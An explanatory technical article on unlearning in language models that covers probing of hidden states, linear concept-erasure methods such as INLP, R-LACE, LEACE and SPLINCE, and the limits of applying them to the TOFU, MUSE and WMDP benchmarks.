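# Unlearning by making knowledge undecodable: linear erasure and training against probes

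## What it means for knowledge to be decodable from a model

Machine unlearning means trying to remove something a trained machine-learning model has learned, without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers asked what that right could mean for a model already trained on that data. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the targets for removal grew to include copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

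One family of unlearning methods edits a language model until a separate classifier, called a probe, can no longer recover the target knowledge from the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Some of these methods apply a linear formula that removes the part of the numbers carrying the information. Others train the model against probes, which the researchers keep refitting as the model changes. A successful edit makes the knowledge undecodable for those probes, but it is harder to determine whether the knowledge is also gone from the model.

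### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character from a fixed vocabulary. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) traces how one factual question is processed by LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights (the adjustable numbers set by training). The question comes from a BBC news story: in what year, according to Elton John, did Paul O'Grady host the stag party for him and David Furnish? The answer is 2005.

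The model first turns each token of the question into a list of 4,096 numbers. Its 32 layers then update these lists in turn. Each layer combines a token's list with information from the lists of earlier tokens, then passes the result through a small neural network. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the list that layer produces for it. By the last few layers, the hidden state at the end of the question must contain whatever information the model will use to begin its answer.

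An output layer then converts the final hidden state R into a prediction. It computes V = WR + b, where W is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, b is a list of constants and V holds one score per token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. For each token i, it divides exp(V_i) by the sum of exp(V_j) over the whole vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. LLaMA2 splits numbers into single digits, so it writes a year one digit at a time, and 2005 and 2004 differ only in the last digit.

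After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004. Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained a probe on the hidden states of layer 28 (of layers 0 to 31), and the probe produced the correct answer, 2005. With two other unlearning methods, the model answered 2001 and 2000, and the probe at layer 28 again produced 2005. This one question is only an illustration, because a blind guess at the final digit would be right one time in ten. The mechanism is general, though, because the output layer is only one way of reading a hidden state, and different hidden states can yield the same probabilities. A model's answers therefore may not reveal all the information in its hidden states.

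### How researchers train and score a probe

A probe is a small model that learns to predict something from a language model's hidden states while the language model itself stays frozen. In *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026), for example, two small language models learned the birth cities of invented people, each born in one of twelve cities. To test whether a model encodes the cities, the researcher feeds it a prompt that stops just before the answer, such as a name followed by "was born in the city of", and records the hidden state h of the last token at some layer. For each city k, a linear probe has a list of weights w_k and a constant b_k, and computes the score w_k · h + b_k. Training adjusts the weights to give the right city as much probability as possible on the training prompts.

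The probe should be tested on people who were not in its training data. Each invented person appears in six differently worded prompts. If some of the six were used for training and the rest for testing, the probe could learn to match a name to a city without using any of the language model's knowledge. Kaleem therefore put all prompts about one person in either the training set or the test set. The probe can then succeed only if the model represents a birth in Vienna in a similar way for everyone born there.

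A probe's accuracy needs a baseline. With twelve equally common cities, random guessing is right 8.3% of the time; with four answer options, it is right 25% of the time. Uneven classes raise the baseline. If 70% of a set of biographies describe men, a probe that always answers "man" scores 70% without using any information from the model. Chance accuracy in practice can also differ slightly from the calculated figure, so Kaleem adds an empirical baseline, the same model retrained without the facts. Probes on that model scored 0.10, so a score of 0.10 on an unlearned model is not evidence that knowledge remains.

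Some probes instead make a yes-or-no prediction. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, train linear probes to tell whether a passage belonged to the data the model was supposed to forget. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen forgotten passage above a randomly chosen other one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high value means that the model still processes the two groups of passages differently, which matters for privacy, but it does not mean that anyone could extract the facts in them.

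### Linear, nonlinear and generative probes

Researchers tend to start with linear probes, which compute one weighted sum of the hidden state per class, because such probes are too simple to work out an answer on their own. If a linear probe succeeds, the information was already explicit in the hidden state. The model's later layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so they can in principle read whatever a linear probe can.

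A linear probe can miss information that the hidden states contain. Suppose the hidden states of one class cluster around a point and those of the other class form a ring around the cluster. No straight boundary separates the two, but a closed curve does. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can learn that curve. However, a stronger probe can also learn more of the task from its own training, so it becomes more important to compare the results with those from a model that was never taught the knowledge.

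A generative probe predicts vocabulary tokens, so it can write out an answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues fit one at each layer they examine, giving it the same form as the model's output layer and initializing it with the output layer's values. They train it on 80% of the question-answer pairs that the model should have forgotten and score it on the other 20%, counting errors only on the answer tokens. Each prediction is still a set of weighted sums, but the probe can extract more because it can output any vocabulary token and each token it writes is added to the text for the next step. They argue for the method on the grounds that a model can fail a multiple-choice question when unlearning merely scrambles the ranking of a few candidate tokens at one position, while its hidden states would still support a full answer.

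That case seems right, though the probe's size is a concern. For LLaMA2-7B, a probe of this form has about 131 million parameters (32,000 vocabulary tokens times 4,096 hidden dimensions). It can learn what the answers generally look like from the 80% of the data it trains on, which may explain some of its success on the remaining 20%.

Goel and colleagues define information as what a decoder from a specified family can extract, so what counts as decodable depends on the probe. In this sense, "undecodable" always means undecodable by a certain kind of probe, at certain layers, on certain prompts.

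### Forget sets, retain sets and three benchmarks

The usual formal set-up, which *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) follows, divides the training data into a forget set, whose knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set, on which the model should stay the same. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. *Position* (2026) defines unlearning by this ideal, so lowering the probability of certain outputs or teaching the model to refuse counts as unlearning only if the resulting model resembles the one trained on the retain set alone.

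Developers rarely retrain, because of the cost. They also cannot find a fact in the weights and delete it like a row in a database, a point central to the critique in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). The paper adds that even full retraining removes only particular pieces of data. A model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spider-Man may still be able to draw something like him from everything else it learned. The ideal of the retrained model is therefore clearest for discrete records and becomes vaguer for broader targets, such as virology.

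Most of the evidence on undecodability comes from three benchmarks, which sit at different points on that range.

TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers first fine-tune a model (train it briefly on extra data) on all the authors, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them from other data. A model fine-tuned only on the other authors is therefore an exact reference for successful forgetting, and training it takes relatively little compute.

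MUSE uses real text. Its news part randomly divides BBC articles published after August 2023 into articles to forget, articles to retain and articles the model never sees. In its books part, the model must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep the information about them in a fan encyclopaedia. Research on probes repeatedly uses two of MUSE's scores. Verbatim memorisation compares the model's continuation of a passage with the original, and knowledge memorisation checks the model's answers to questions about the content.

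WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry with four-option questions. The first version, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), has 4,157 of them. The questions cover information that is related to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it, so that publishing them does little harm. The forget sets are separate collections of documents that each stand in for a whole field, with research papers for biology and documents from GitHub for cybersecurity. WMDP doesn't include a reference model retrained without these documents, so it measures success against the 25% accuracy expected from guessing.

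### NPO and RMU

Negative preference optimization (NPO), introduced by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), is a standard point of comparison for unlearning methods. It lowers the probability p of each forget-set answer relative to p_orig, the probability the original model gave it, by minimising the average of (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p_orig)^β), where β is a positive constant. The training signal weakens as p falls, whereas plain gradient ascent, an older method that trains in reverse on the forget set, keeps changing the model after the answer is gone and soon reduces its output to gibberish.

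*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) as fine-tuning the model until forget-set text produces hidden states close to a single random vector at one chosen layer. A second loss term keeps the hidden states of retain-set text near those of a frozen copy of the original model. RMU comes from the same project as WMDP, whose first version steered along directions computed by contrasting "you are a novice" and "you are an expert" prompts.

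Neither NPO nor RMU optimises for undecodability. NPO's loss has no term for hidden states, and RMU changes them without using a probe.

### From protected attributes to knowledge

Optimising for undecodability began in fairness research, before language-model unlearning. A system that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography should not rely on the person's gender. Deleting words such as "she" does not prevent it from doing so, because the rest of the wording also reflects gender, and so do the hidden states. Researchers took online biographies labelled with occupation and gender, and looked for a way to change the hidden states so that a probe could not predict gender but a classifier could still predict occupation. Changing representations so that a labelled property can no longer be predicted from them is called concept erasure. INLP, an early method, finds and removes predictive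 directions one after another, and LEACE later erased the property in a single closed-form step.

Li and colleagues list the erasure of gender among the forerunners of their work on hazardous knowledge. Erasure is attractive for unlearning because it acts on the hidden states and comes with a definite test, and LEACE also has a proof about linear probes. Methods that act on outputs leave open what the hidden states still contain. But erasure is hard to transfer to unlearning because gender in these datasets is a single label with two values, and no such label exists for everything a model knows about a book or a branch of biology. Training the model against probes is partly a response to this problem, since a generative probe needs no label other than the text itself.

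### Three claims about an unlearned model

Reports of successful unlearning can mean different things. The weakest claim is that the model no longer shows the knowledge in its output, giving wrong answers or none, even to rephrased questions. A stronger claim is that probes no longer find the knowledge in the hidden states. The strongest is that the weights no longer hold it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks similar ideas, from behavioural suppression through weakened internal representations to true forgetting.

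The gap between outputs and hidden states is the easier one to demonstrate. Kaleem applied NPO only to the top layers of the models and froze everything below, so the facts had to survive in the lower layers. When asked for the birth cities, these models did about as badly as the never-taught model. Comparing the two person by person gave an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, close to chance. Linear probes at the last layer separated them with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89.

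A probe reads the hidden states that a model computes for the prompts it receives, while the weights determine what the model would compute for any input and how readily further training would change it. Researchers examine the weights indirectly with a relearning test, in which they briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and measure how much of the knowledge returns. Kaleem fine-tuned on the birth cities of half the forgotten people and tested the model on the other half. One half's birth cities give no clue to the other's, so if the model improves more than a model that was never taught these facts, the extra improvement must come from something left in the weights.

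On the larger of the two models, RMU lowered probe accuracy to 0.10, the same as in the never-taught model, but the relearning gain still clearly separated the two, with an AUROC of 0.82. For NPO the separation was much weaker, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.61. Kaleem's models have only 124 million and 596 million weights, the forget set covers 48 people, and the work is a single-author preprint, so the sizes of these effects may well differ in larger systems. But the RMU result need not be large or typical to show that knowledge can remain in a model when probes find none.

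## Removing a concept with linear projections: INLP, R-LACE and LEACE

Every linear probe must fail when the hidden states meet an exact condition, and a formula can change the hidden states so that they meet it. Both came out of research on removing attributes such as gender, where the first methods removed far more than necessary.

Researchers turned to linear methods partly because training networks to hide an attribute had often failed. Several groups had trained networks against a classifier that predicted the attribute from the hidden states, rewarding the network whenever the classifier was wrong. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg found that new classifiers of the same design could often still extract the attribute afterwards. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) cited this result and proposed a simpler method, which leaves the network unchanged and multiplies its hidden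 states by a fixed matrix.

INLP, R-LACE and LEACE all replace a hidden state x, a list of d numbers, with r(x) = Px + b, where P is a d-by-d matrix and b is a list of constants. Researchers compute P and b from a sample of hidden states with known labels z, and can then apply the map to new, unlabeled hidden states. P is a projection, meaning it flattens the space along certain directions and applying it a second time changes nothing.

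To compare the methods on a small example, suppose each hidden state has two coordinates, x1 and x2, and belongs to one of two equally likely classes, with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The covariance matrix over both classes together is [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The class means differ only in x1, but x2 still matters because it helps to predict x1.

### INLP: train a classifier, project, repeat

A linear probe for a two-valued label scores a hidden state x by computing w · x plus a constant. Moving x in a direction perpendicular to w does not change the score, and these perpendicular directions make up the null space of w. The matrix I − wwᵀ/(w · w), where I is the identity matrix, projects x onto the null space by subtracting its component along w. The probe then gives every hidden state the same score.

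A new probe, trained on the projected hidden states, may still succeed by using other directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats the step:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden states.
2. Project the hidden states onto the classifier's null space.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and project again. Stop when a new classifier cannot beat a constant guess of the commonest label, or after a set number of rounds.
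4. Combine the rounds into a single matrix P.

Each new classifier's weights are perpendicular to all the earlier ones, because the data no longer vary in those directions. P is therefore a projection onto the directions perpendicular to all the classifiers' weights. With a two-valued label, each round removes one dimension. Within a round, the projection changes each hidden state as little as possible, moving it to the nearest point where that classifier's weights give zero.

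Over several rounds, the projections can change the hidden states much more than necessary. In the example, a least-squares classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.5). It gives x2 a negative weight because subtracting half of x2 cancels some of the variation in x1 that is unrelated to the class. Projecting onto the null space of (1, −0.5) leaves the hidden states on a line through (0.5, 1) and moves the class means to (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4). The means still differ, so a second classifier beats chance. The second round removes the only remaining direction and sends every hidden state to (0, 0). This makes the label unpredictable but also erases all other information, and the mean squared change is 2 + 1 = 3.

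Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on word vectors from GloVe, an older technique that represents each word as one fixed list of numbers. They used the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier separated the male-biased from the female-biased words perfectly before the projection, but its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. Learning the directions from data worked better than picking them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", left it at 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in such vectors, though later work cast doubt on that number.

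### R-LACE: a game between a probe and a projection

INLP finds the best classifier first and only then responds to it. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, optimised both sides together. Their objective is

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θ · Pxₙ),

where θ holds the probe's weights, yₙ is the label of the n-th hidden state xₙ, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of prediction error. The probe's weights lower the loss while the projection raises it. P may remove at most k directions, and the researcher picks the smallest k at which the loss is as high as it can go.

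When the probe is a linear regression, the game has an exact solution. P removes a single direction, the covariance between the hidden states and the label. The probe can then do no better than always guessing the average label, so its squared error equals the label's variance. In the example, the covariance points along (1, 0), so P sends (x1, x2) to (0, x2). INLP instead starts by removing (1, −0.5), the weight vector of the best regression. Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) used this difference to prove that INLP does not in general find the smallest set of directions to remove.

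For classification they found no exact solution. The difficulty is the set of allowed matrices, because the point halfway between two projections is usually not a projection, and gradient methods do badly on sets with gaps of this kind. Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE) fills the gaps by also allowing every weighted average of the projections. The enlarged set, known as the Fantope, consists of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. R-LACE then alternates three steps:

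1. Hold P fixed and take a gradient step on θ that lowers the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and take a gradient step on P that raises it.
3. Move P back to the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

### The condition under which every linear probe fails

The 2020 paper called a set of vectors linearly guarded when no linear classifier predicts the label more accurately than a guess of the majority class. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, instead defined hidden states as linearly guarding a label if, for every convex loss, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex when the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses, as with squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The two definitions are similar but not identical. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong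 Thing*, point out that a linear score that does not come from minimising a convex loss may still rank the classes better than chance.

Belrose and colleagues proved that, under the loss-based definition, hidden states linearly guard a label exactly when every class has the same mean hidden state.

One direction of the proof assumes that every class has the same mean hidden state. Because the loss is convex, any linear probe's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class mean. Since the means are equal, the probe makes the same prediction at each of them, so its overall loss is at least that of always guessing that prediction.

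The other direction starts from the best constant guess under cross-entropy, which assigns each class i a probability equal to its frequency pᵢ. Now let the probe's weights for class i move slightly away from zero. The slope of the loss with respect to those weights is

pᵢ (E[x] − E[x | z = i]),

the frequency times the gap between the overall mean and the class mean. If the gap is not zero, a small step in the right direction lowers the loss, and the probe beats the constant guess. Guardedness therefore requires every gap to be zero.

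Guardedness is equivalent to zero covariance between every coordinate of x and every class indicator. Let zᵢ be 1 for hidden states in class i and 0 for all others. Then Cov(x, zᵢ) = pᵢ (E[x | z = i] − E[x]), which is the slope above with its sign reversed. These covariances are all zero exactly when the class means are equal. Guardedness is also equivalent to what fairness researchers call statistical parity for linear functions, meaning that any weighted sum of the coordinates has the same average in every class.

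Let C be the matrix whose columns are the covariances Cov(x, zᵢ). Replacing x with Px + b changes C to PC, so the edit achieves guardedness exactly when PC = 0. P therefore only has to map the column space of C to zero. With k classes, that space has at most k − 1 dimensions, because the columns of C add up to zero. With two classes, it is spanned by the difference between the class means.

The estimate of dozens to hundreds of gender directions may therefore overstate how many need to be removed. It counted the directions that successive classifiers used, and a classifier's weights need not point along the difference in means. INLP can remove direction after direction while part of that difference remains, as in the two-dimensional example. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had already reached a similar view by experiment in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the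 Bush*. They compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection of word vectors along the difference between the class means. The single projection guarded gender about as well and disturbed the rest of the space less, changing fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP scored better on one test of bias, though, which measures how closely groups of words associate with one another.

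### Deriving LEACE

Many matrices satisfy PC = 0, including the zero matrix. Belrose and colleagues chose P and b to make the edit as small as possible, minimising the average of ‖Px + b − x‖². They called the result least-squares concept erasure (LEACE).

The best b leaves the overall mean μ unchanged, so we can assume the hidden states have mean zero. Squared distance is a sum over coordinates, and row i of P affects only coordinate i of the output, so the problem splits into d separate ones. The i-th problem is to find the weighted sum of all the coordinates that is closest to xᵢ on average, among the sums that have zero covariance with the label.

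These weighted sums behave like vectors with covariance as their dot product. Two sums are perpendicular when they are uncorrelated, and the closest allowed sum to xᵢ is its perpendicular projection onto the set of sums uncorrelated with the label. A change of coordinates called whitening turns covariance into the ordinary dot product, so that the projection can be computed with ordinary geometry. Whitening multiplies x by S = Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ, after which every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate.

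LEACE then has three steps:

1. Whiten the hidden state by computing S(x − μ).
2. Project out the directions that correlate with the label. After whitening these are the columns of SC, and Π denotes the orthogonal projection onto their span.
3. Undo the whitening with S⁻¹.

The formula is r(x) = x − S⁻¹ΠS(x − μ). If the hidden states do not vary in some direction, S has no inverse, so the formula uses a generalised inverse instead.

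The argument also works for any weighted sum of the coordinates, so LEACE preserves each such sum as well as any affine eraser (a map of the form Px + b) could. Its edit is therefore the smallest under ordinary distance and under any other distance that comes from an inner product, so nobody has to decide beforehand which coordinates matter most. This result covers only affine maps, and a map with access to each hidden state's label can make a smaller edit.

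In the two-class example, C reduces to one direction c = (1, 0), and the map subtracts c times (c · Σ⁻¹x)/(c · Σ⁻¹c) from x. The inverse of Σ = [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] is [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 2]] divided by 1.75. The numerator is therefore (x1 − 0.5·x2)/1.75 and the denominator is 1/1.75, so the ratio is x1 − 0.5·x2. Subtracting this from the first coordinate sends (x1, x2) to (0.5·x2, x2).

It is easy to check this answer without the formula. Any P that flattens (1, 0) has a first column of zeros, so it must send (x1, x2) to (s·x2, t·x2) for some numbers s and t. The mean squared change is

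(2 − s + s²) + (1 − t)²,

where the first part is the average of (x1 − s·x2)² and uses the variance of x1 (2), the covariance (0.5) and the variance of x2 (1). The minimum is at s = 0.5 and t = 1, where the change is 1.75. The orthogonal projection, which sends (x1, x2) to (0, x2), has s = 0 and t = 1, and its change is 2. Both maps put the two class means at (0, 0), since x2 averages zero in each class, so both defeat every linear probe. LEACE does it with a smaller edit because it fills the first coordinate with 0.5·x2, the best linear prediction of x1 from the part of the hidden state that has nothing to do with the label.

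The orthogonal projection measures x along (1, 0) and subtracts along the same direction. LEACE also subtracts along (1, 0), the difference in means, but it measures x along (1, −0.5), the weights of the best classifier. A projection that measures in one direction and subtracts in another is called oblique. Before 2023 most researchers assumed that the eraser that changes the hidden states least must be an orthogonal projection, because an orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. The assumption fails because PC = 0 only requires P to map the columns of C to zero. It doesn't determine the subspace P projects onto, so LEACE can choose the one that changes the hidden states least.

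An oblique projection can lengthen vectors, as the example's map does when it sends (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). When Belrose and colleagues erased a property at every layer of a language model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, the hidden states at certain layers of some models grew until the computation broke down. They fixed this by averaging the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal one, weighted so that the total variance did not grow. The average still erases the property, because if PC = 0 and QC = 0, any weighted average of P and Q also gives zero when multiplied by C.

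LEACE needs only means and covariances, which a program can update batch by batch without storing hidden states. The same formula works for a numerical label such as age, provided the probe is a least-squares regression. The means and covariances are estimated from a sample, and He and colleagues note that guardedness holds exactly on that sample but is not guaranteed on new data.

### Oracle LEACE: when the labels are available at run time

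EleutherAI, a research group whose members co-wrote the LEACE paper, describes in a blog post a variant for cases where the researcher knows the label of every hidden state to be edited. Oracle LEACE predicts x from z by least squares and keeps what is left over:

x′ = x − C Σ_zz⁺ (z − E[z]),

where Σ_zz⁺ is the generalised inverse of the label's own covariance matrix. For two equally common classes this amounts to shifting each class by half the difference in means. In the example, (1, 0) comes off every hidden state in the first class and goes onto every one in the second. The means meet at (0, 0), and the mean squared change is only 1, against 1.75 for LEACE. All the variation within each class survives.

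Oracle LEACE's smaller edit depends on the label and can therefore reveal it. Suppose a coordinate takes only whole-number values and its class means differ by 0.5. Oracle LEACE moves one class up by 0.25 and the other down by 0.25, so the part after the decimal point now identifies the label perfectly. EleutherAI warns of this effect and reports that, in its preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It recommends Oracle LEACE mainly for hidden states inside a frozen model, which isn't trained on the edited states and so can't learn to use these traces. Ordinary LEACE never uses the label of the hidden state it edits, so it cannot add information about that label.

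### SPLINCE: protecting a task as well

The smallest edit is not necessarily the one that does least harm to a particular task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added a second requirement to LEACE. Their method, SPLINCE (also written SPLICE), takes the label z to erase and a task label y to protect. It looks for the smallest edit that satisfies both

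P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y).

The first condition ensures linear guardedness, and the second keeps the covariance between the hidden states and the task label unchanged. A solution exists when no direction must be both erased and preserved. As in LEACE, the solution has a closed form that whitens the hidden states, projects them obliquely and then unwhitens them.

Suppose the covariance with the task label in the example points along (1, 1). SPLINCE must send (1, 0) to zero and leave (1, 1) unchanged, so it maps (x1, x2) to (x2, x2). LEACE would map (1, 1) to (0.5, 1). The mean squared change is 2 for SPLINCE and 1.75 for LEACE, so protecting the task makes the edit slightly larger. If the task covariance points along (1, 2) instead, the two methods agree, because (1, 0) and (1, 2) are perpendicular after whitening and LEACE therefore already preserves (1, 2). If it points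 along (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (1, 0) before whitening but not after, SPLINCE becomes the plain orthogonal projection.

Holstege and colleagues also proved that the choice between two projections sometimes doesn't matter when both remove the same directions but map the hidden states to different subspaces. Retraining a linear classifier on each set of edited hidden states produces identical predictions, provided there is no penalty on the size of the weights and the loss has a unique minimum. In the example, the maps to (0, x2), (0.5·x2, x2) and (x2, x2) each keep only x2, so a new classifier gets the same information from all three.

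The differences do matter when the classifier's training penalises large weights or when no one retrains what comes after the edit. Researchers seldom retrain a language model's output layer because doing so takes too much computing power or data. Holstege and colleagues expect SPLINCE to outperform LEACE and similar erasers in both situations. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) tested erasers on four datasets and found that LEACE and SPLINCE led to the same task accuracy on three and differed by half a percentage point on the fourth, which supports the theorem.

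### How much each method removes, and what it costs

The most direct comparison uses the biographies labelled with profession and gender. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) and Belrose and colleagues each removed gender from the final hidden states of BERT, an early language model from Google, and tested how well a linear classifier could still predict a person's profession. Both papers also report a gender gap, which is the difference between the shares of women and men in each profession whom the classifier identifies correctly, combined across professions as a root mean square.

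| | INLP | LEACE | LEACE, classifier refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| Profession accuracy before | 80.9% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Profession accuracy after | 75.2% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Gender gap before | 0.184 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Gender gap after | 0.095 | 0.084 | 0.158 |

LEACE removed one direction and lowered accuracy by about two points, while INLP removed 300 and lowered it by almost six. The comparison somewhat favors LEACE. The starting accuracies differ, which suggests that the set-ups were not the same, and INLP had a harder target. In each round, Ravfogel and colleagues trained the gender classifier only on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, so that gender would become unpredictable within professions as well as overall. That probably explains part of INLP's larger drop in accuracy, and also why its gap stayed at 0.095 even though the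 researchers refitted the profession classifier after the projection. Refitting after LEACE brought most of the gap back.

Belrose and colleagues also used INLP, R-LACE and LEACE to remove gender from the same BERT hidden states. They varied the number of directions INLP and R-LACE could remove, from 1 to 100, and measured how well a classifier could still predict gender and how far the hidden states had moved. Only LEACE reduced the classifier to chance accuracy with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about 100 times faster because it needs no gradient-based training.

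The gap widens with more classes. In another experiment, the same researchers erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one BERT layer at a time to find out where BERT relies on this information. They measured how much worse it predicted missing words after each erasure. With 18 categories, LEACE removed 17 directions. Twenty rounds of INLP, each with a classifier for all 18 categories, removed 360 of the model's 768 dimensions, and a new classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category. The damage to BERT's predictions peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Because INLP had deleted almost half of the space, its result is weak evidence about parts of speech in particular.

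Even a perfect eraser can reduce task accuracy when the task and the attribute are correlated. Pont and Garth measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of task class and attribute the classifier handled worst. They counted only edits after which a linear probe's chance-adjusted score for the attribute was below 10%. On biographies, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.8% to about 59% with each of INLP, LEACE, R-LACE and SPLINCE. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the type of bird is correlated with the background, it fell from 56.5% to 13.7% with LEACE and 27.9% with INLP. INLP's edit was less complete, with a probe score of 6.9%, which may explain some of its advantage. On tweets by speakers of different dialects, worst-group accuracy rose by more than ten points with all four methods, and on a set of online comments it hardly changed.

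He and colleagues attribute the losses to overlapping differences between class means. If most nurses in the data are women and most surgeons are men, the difference between the average hidden states for women and men partly coincides with the difference between those for nurses and surgeons, so erasing the first also removes part of the second. They derived an approximate formula that predicts the loss from statistics of the unedited hidden states. On celebrity photographs, its predictions tracked the measured losses across 85 pairs of facial attributes, with one attribute in each pair erased and the other kept.

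## From attributes to facts: choosing what a linear eraser should remove

INLP and LEACE need a label for every hidden state they are fitted on. WMDP, TOFU and MUSE have no label comparable to gender in the biographies, so anyone who wants to erase their content linearly has to define one. The choice of label probably matters more than the choice of eraser. LEACE equalises the class means for whatever label it is given and otherwise changes the hidden state as little as possible.

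### Labels that leave the facts in place

The simplest label for WMDP marks each text as hazardous or harmless. With two classes, LEACE removes one direction. Let c be the difference between the class means and w the direction along which LEACE measures, scaled so that w · c = 1. The edit subtracts (w · (x − μ)) c from a hidden state x. Now take the hidden states x and x′ of two hazardous questions about different pathogens. Before the edit they differ by x − x′, and afterwards by

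x − x′ − (w · (x − x′)) c.

Erasure changes the difference between the two questions' activations only along c. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the other 4,095 still separate the questions as well as before. A linear probe can no longer tell hazardous text from harmless text, but a probe that tells one pathogen from another loses very little accuracy. The edit could even do harm, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has to recognise them. If its refusals depend on the erased direction, it may start answering more of those requests.

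WMDP's multiple-choice format offers another label, the letter of the correct option. Four letters make four classes, so LEACE removes three directions. The output layer computes each letter's score as a weighted sum of the final hidden state. If LEACE erases the letter there, the average score of each letter no longer depends on which option is correct, and the model's accuracy would probably fall to about the 25% expected from guessing. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), which removes the knowledge by fine-tuning, also uses 25% as its criterion for success. But the correct letter is a property of the test, since shuffling the options changes it without changing the biology. If someone asks the question without any options, the model has no letter to choose, so the erasure has nothing relevant to remove.

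Erasing the letter would probably also hurt accuracy on every other subject, because the model has to write "C" the same way whether the question is about viruses or law. Researchers usually check for such damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test with roughly 14,000 questions on 57 subjects (*ICCU*, 2026). A large drop in MMLU accuracy would show that the edit had made the model worse at multiple-choice questions in general.

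A label for forget-set membership looks closer to the purpose of unlearning, but what it erases depends on the retain set. On WMDP, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses specialist papers and documents as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set, so the membership label is almost the same as a topic label. MUSE splits its news articles at random into forget and retain sets, and the model trained on both. Apart from chance, the two sets should have the same mean hidden state, which leaves LEACE with nothing systematic to remove.

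Articles the model never saw would give a more useful contrast. The difference in means would then reflect how the model processes familiar text, and erasing it could defeat linear probes like those of Goel and colleagues, which detect whether a passage belonged to the forget set. That would help with privacy. But the model is also familiar with the articles it should retain, so the edit would change how it processes those too. The answer to a question about a forgotten article, such as the year of the stag party, would also still differ from other answers in the thousands of dimensions that remain.

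### Erasing the answers themselves

The remaining option is to use the answer as the label. This works well when many questions share a small set of answers. Kaleem's invented people were born in twelve cities, so LEACE could make the city linearly undecodable by removing at most 11 directions. But it would do so for everyone, including the people whose birthplaces the model should keep. Erasing the city only for the people to be forgotten would require a way to identify them first.

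Most knowledge does not come in shared categories. The answers in TOFU are sentences about one author each, so the natural approach gives every question its own class. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 40, 200 and 400 questions for TOFU's three forget sets, the largest of which goes by the name forget10. WMDP, in the version that *ICCU* describes, has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. With k classes LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions, which gives the following limits for a model with 4,096 dimensions:

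| Label | Classes | Most directions removed | Share of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous or harmless text | 2 | 1 | 0.02% |
| Letter of the correct option | 4 | 3 | 0.07% |
| Author, TOFU forget10 | 20 | 19 | 0.5% |
| Question, TOFU forget10 | 400 | 399 | 9.7% |
| Question, WMDP biology | 1,273 | 1,272 | 31% |
| Question, all of WMDP | 3,668 | 3,667 | 90% |

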